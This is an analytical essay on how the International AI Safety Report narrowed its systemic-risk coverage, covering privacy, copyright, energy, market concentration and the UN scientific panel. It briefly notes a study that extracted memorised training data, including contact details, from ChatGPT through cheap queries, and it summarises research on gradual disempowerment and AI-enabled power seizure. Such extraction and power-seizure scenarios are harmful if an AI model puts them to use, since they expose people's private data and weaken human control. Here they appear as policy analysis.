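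There is no established method for modelling how such failures would spread, and the 2025 report identifies this as the main gap in the evidence. An estimate would require knowing which institutions use which model, for which decisions, and whether they have a substitute. Companies rarely publish this information. Proposed remedies such as technical standards and audits make an individual model less likely to fail, but do little to reduce the number of institutions that depend on it.

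There is more evidence about the infrastructure that AI systems run on. In October 2025, a fault in one Amazon cloud region in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging services in several countries for much of a day. The IEA reports that combatants have targeted data centres in conflict zones, and that a shortage of the memory used in AI chips will probably last at least until the end of 2027. The 2024 and 2025 editions concentrate on flaws in AI systems and on cyberattacks, and their scenarios don't include physical attacks on data centres.

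### Privacy

The Interim Report discussed two ways AI could harm privacy: a model could reveal personal details from its training data, or somebody could use a model to find or infer such details. The 2025 edition sorts privacy risks into training risks, use risks and intentional harm risks. Use risks are largely new. They arise because companies increasingly connect models to emails, medical records and other private documents, so that the models can look up information while answering. That information can then leak even if it was never in the training data.

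The International AI Safety Report judges that these new risks "have not materialised at scale" and says that researchers have found no evidence of explicit privacy violations using general-purpose AI. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the report's own definition, which counts non-consensual deepfakes as a privacy harm. The same edition also has a separate section on the harm that fake content does to individuals.

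Their most specific claim is that no major AI vendor had reported a high-profile leak of user or commercial information. They consider this meaningful because most jurisdictions require companies to disclose breaches of personal data. But OpenAI had disclosed such a breach in March 2023, after a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and later said the bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Italy's data protection authority cited the breach when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT later that month.

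The claim might be defensible if it covers only the months after the Interim Report, since it appears in a paragraph about new developments. Even then, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that none occurred. At the end of January 2025, the security company Wiz revealed that it had found a database that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some of its business users from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier.

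All three incidents were ordinary software or security failures, and none involved a model repeating what it had memorised. The Interim Report had claimed only that there were no well-documented cases of chatbots learning from one user's conversations and leaking them to another, which these incidents don't contradict. Memorisation is well established. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages from its training data, some with people's contact details. Nobody has to report a breach when a model reveals such details to an ordinary user, and the person they belong to would probably never know.

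### Copyright and access to data

The new evidence on copyright is about how rights holders have reacted to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically and collect much of AI developers' training data. A website can ask crawlers to stay away in a text file called robots.txt, but they can ignore the request. The 2025 Report finds that websites have put up more barriers to AI developers' crawlers, partly because they don't trust the crawlers to comply.

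*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre (a member of the report's writing group) and colleagues, is the best-known study of this. They examined the crawling rules (robots.txt files) and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets. In one of these datasets, C4, the crawling rules by then barred crawlers from about 5% of all the text, and from 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions were less than a year old. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, so many sites prohibit in their terms what their robots.txt files allow.

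The researchers' data ended in April 2024, so much of the change had already happened when the Interim Report came out that May. The 2025 edition's summary box nevertheless says rights holders have been restricting access "since" the Interim Report. The body of the section says more carefully that *evidence* of this has emerged since May 2024.

These restrictions also affect people who don't train AI models, because a site that blocks crawlers broadly also blocks those used by search engines, web archives and academic researchers. Large AI companies can buy licences, and they still have the copies they made before the restrictions. The restrictions may therefore strengthen the companies that prompted them, which links copyright to market concentration.

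The report continued to judge that the law on training with copyrighted work without permission was unsettled and varied by country. The 2025 report separates three questions: whether a developer may collect the data, whether it may train on them, and whether the model's output infringes copyright. Courts have since given different answers to each. In June 2025, a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an American exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same district decided for Meta, but wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances because the output could flood the market for the originals. In November, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright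 because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

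## The dispute over what the section should cover

Courts began to rule on AI training and copyright in 2025, but the 2026 Report no longer had a section that would cover the rulings, because its writers had decided to cover fewer risks. The reasons they gave apply to some of the dropped subjects much better than to others.

### Limits from the start

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both state that they do not aim to assess all of AI's effects, and they mention its benefits in particular. This limit matters little for labour markets, because any estimate of the net effect on jobs has to count the new ones. It matters more for copyright, where a report can describe what authors lose without covering any benefits.

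Bengio said the 2024 report left out narrow AI because the team had little time and because general-purpose AI was advancing faster and was less well understood. He acknowledged that narrow AI can also do serious harm, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and bad medical advice. He left military uses, including autonomous weapons, to other forums.

The Interim Report already concentrated on general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which were among the best of early 2024. In 2026 the report also began to select risks by whether they arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. For example, the electricity that GPT-4 Turbo used was plainly within the scope of the Interim Report, but whether it would count as a frontier risk is much less clear.

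### The reasons given in 2026

Bengio writes in his foreword to the 2026 Report that the team narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation". He doesn't say whom they consulted or what advice they got.

One of his two reasons is that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues connect this to what they call the evidence dilemma: governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, so the writers chose to focus there.

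His other reason is that a narrower report would complement the work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The writers also appeal to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. In their summary, it lists misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier risks, and human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader concerns. They leave the broader concerns to others. Labour markets are on neither list, so the Declaration doesn't help explain why that subject stayed.

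The footnote on the narrower scope introduces its examples with "such as", so omitting the AI divide and market concentration isn't an error, but a reader could easily miss that those topics are gone. Another foreword could even suggest the opposite, because in it Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes that the 2026 Report reviews wider impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and "concentration of power". The report has headings for labour markets and human autonomy but not for concentration of power.

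The 2026 Report still covers parts of the dropped subjects in other sections, mostly as facts about how AI is developing. It lists energy as a possible bottleneck for AI progress. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is evidence about market concentration, and notes that AI use probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Report also describes distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation could narrow the AI divide by letting developers with less money build capable systems, although it can't advance the frontier because it needs the stronger model first.

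The section dropped these subjects because of an added requirement that a risk be "emerging". The definition of systemic risks would not have excluded them. The 2026 report defines systemic risks as those that result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy", which covers both rising electricity use and a banking system that depends on one model.

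### Whether the reasons fit the subjects

The requirement works best for labour markets and copyright. How many jobs AI can do depends directly on the capabilities of the best systems, and economists disagree widely about the outcome. Copyright disputes are mostly about whether a developer may copy a book, and the answer doesn't change much when the resulting model gets better at mathematics. Privacy is partly similar to copyright, since the best-known leaks came from ordinary software and security failures.

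There is also a reasonable case for dropping energy. Electricity use can be metered, and the International Energy Agency already publishes forecasts based on better data than a team of AI researchers is likely to have. The 2025 Report confused water withdrawal with water consumption, which suggests that such a team can make basic mistakes in a field that has its own specialists. Competition authorities could likewise take on market concentration, because they, unlike academics, have legal powers to demand documents.

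But energy use also depends on the frontier, because reasoning models and agents use far more energy per query than a simple text answer does. Bengio himself mentioned energy use in his note on o3. The subject also involves uncertainty, since forecasts for American data centres vary widely.

The omission of market concentration is harder to defend. The market is most concentrated at the frontier because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Researchers lack an established method for modelling how a shared model's failures would spread. If thin evidence is a reason to cover a subject, there was more reason to cover single points of failure than labour markets, for which researchers at least have payroll records and national surveys.

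Human autonomy fits the requirement less well than it first appears to. The study of doctors who became worse at finding growths concerned narrow AI, and people can become attached to a companion chatbot that isn't a frontier model. More capable systems will plausibly persuade better and take over more decisions, which could justify including autonomy, but much the same argument would readmit privacy, because more capable systems can also infer more about people. Outside the systemic section, the 2026 Report keeps harms from AI-generated media, for which it says robust evidence now exists.

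On balance, the requirement explains why the section kept labour markets and dropped copyright. It doesn't explain the treatment of market concentration, and it was consistent with either keeping or dropping energy. The wish to leave subjects to other bodies probably explains more of the selection, so it matters what those bodies cover.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces the idea to an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023, and describes the negotiations over the panel's terms, which Costa Rica and Spain led. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Their terms last three years, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*. The panel reports annually on AI's risks, opportunities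 and impact. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

When the 2026 Report came out in February, the panel had not yet published an assessment. Its first, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), followed on 1 July, just before a conference of governments in Geneva. According to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page, the panel plans shorter briefs on particular themes, and its next annual report is due for a second conference in New York in May 2027.

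The panel has a much broader remit than Bengio's other project. Its members assess benefits as well as risks and discuss narrow AI in medicine, education and farming. Like Bengio's team, they do not prescribe policy. The General Assembly's resolution restricts them to civilian matters, so the panel doesn't fill the gap that the Interim Report left on military AI.

The panel covers the dropped subjects unevenly. It gives a fair amount of space to concentration, estimating that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also argues that firms outside the AI industry pay for the market power of firms that supply chips, cloud services and models. It treats the AI divide as a question of who can influence how AI develops, which is closer to the Interim Report's "Global AI divide" than to the narrower 2025 heading. On privacy,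 it discusses mass surveillance and the intimate data that companion chatbots collect.

The environment gets much less coverage. One bullet point in the section partly named after it lists energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste, with no figures for any of them. The 2025 Report gave the subject eleven pages. The panel's economics section lists copyright among several areas of law that may need more study. Readers who want this kind of international review of either subject still have to use the 2025 Report, whose evidence stops in December 2024.

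The UN panel also covers labour markets and human autonomy, the two subjects that the 2026 Report kept. Its section on the economy includes early employment evidence from the United States and Denmark, and another section covers autonomy and child safety. If UN coverage were enough reason to drop a subject, the Report would have dropped these two as well.

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden raised a different problem in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (July 2026). They argued that the panel had left open how its independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". The panel does state in its report that it had full discretion over the content and that its members do not represent governments, but the Umeå researchers are asking it to demonstrate its independence as well as assert it. If governments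 come to doubt the panel, they will have less reason to rely on it for the subjects that Bengio's team gave up.

### What commentators have said

There seems to be little published criticism of the systemic risks section itself. Most comments on scope concern the whole report or the summit that commissioned it.

Before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the plan to discuss only frontier models. It warned that other kinds of AI also posed risks and that models already in use could cause significant harm, as Tech Monitor reported. The Interim Report partly met the objection by covering bias, privacy and other present-day problems, but only for general-purpose AI. The institute commented on that edition and has since reviewed both full editions. The institute's original objection applies more strongly to the 2026 Report than to either earlier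 edition.

The AI Now Institute also signed a civil society statement that warned against treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on risk (*AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*). The signatories feared that this would further concentrate power in the technology industry. Bengio's project gives companies a smaller role than the one the statement warned against. They review drafts, but no commercial AI developer has an employee in the 2026 writing group. Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who signed the statement, has been a senior adviser to every edition of the report.

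The most detailed discussion of scope was *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), published in August 2024 after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. It pointed out that the Interim Report omitted recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already had large effects on society, and that it covered only risks, although many countries care at least as much about benefits. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel had made a related complaint in a brief dissent, calling the Interim Report's general tone "excessively negative". The stated scope was one answer to this, since a review of risks will naturally dwell on harm. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* also stated near the front that AI helps people and organisations most of the time.

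Pouget and his co-authors proposed two reports rather than a single broader one: a broad report from the UN, written with member states over several years, and an annual report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. They thought a narrow report could frustrate governments that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. They counted France, China and many low-income countries among these governments. But they thought a broad report would take longer to write and give governments more to disagree about, and that Britain and the United States might feel it diluted the discussion of risk.

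This is the best published argument for something like the 2026 narrowing. Two of the co-authors, Scott Singer and Kwan Yee Ng, were in the 2026 writing group, and Ng had also worked on both earlier editions. But Pouget and colleagues proposed limiting the annual report to one kind of AI. They did not suggest dropping any of that AI's effects on society, so their proposal is consistent with keeping all six headings.

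The UN panel also differs from the one proposed in the 2024 paper, which called for governments to help write the UN report, roughly as they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The paper warned that a UN process led only by scientists might weaken the treatment of AI's risks without gaining much political legitimacy. The UN chose independent experts and an annual report, so the two projects resemble each other more than they would have under the paper's proposal. Besides Bengio, at least four of the panel's 40 members have written for the safety report or advised on it. The paper recommended some overlap of this kind but cautioned that too much could slow or compromise the independent report.

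Reactions collected at publication contain little about scope. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* quotes praise for the Interim Report from the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy researcher Marietje Schaake, both senior advisers to the report. The six headings of January 2025 seem to have drawn little comment. In February 2026, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly listed jobs and autonomy as the systemic risks but did not mention the topics that had been dropped. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) listed the environment among the threats covered, which the footnote contradicts.

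Some researchers wanted more attention paid to who holds power, though they were not responding to this section. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and others argued that people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. States and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens, and institutions may drift away from what people want even though each replacement looked sensible. In the same year, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might use AI to seize power, since a leader with AI workers and soldiers would need fewer people to cooperate.

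Douglas, Duvenaud, Davidson and Hadshar all joined the 2026 writing group. Both dangers would grow with AI's capabilities and are very uncertain, so they meet the writers' test for an emerging risk at least as well as companion chatbots do. The two remaining headings cover people's work and judgement, which are parts of the argument about gradual disempowerment. The question of who controls the AI that replaces people would have fit best under the removed headings, market concentration and the AI divide.
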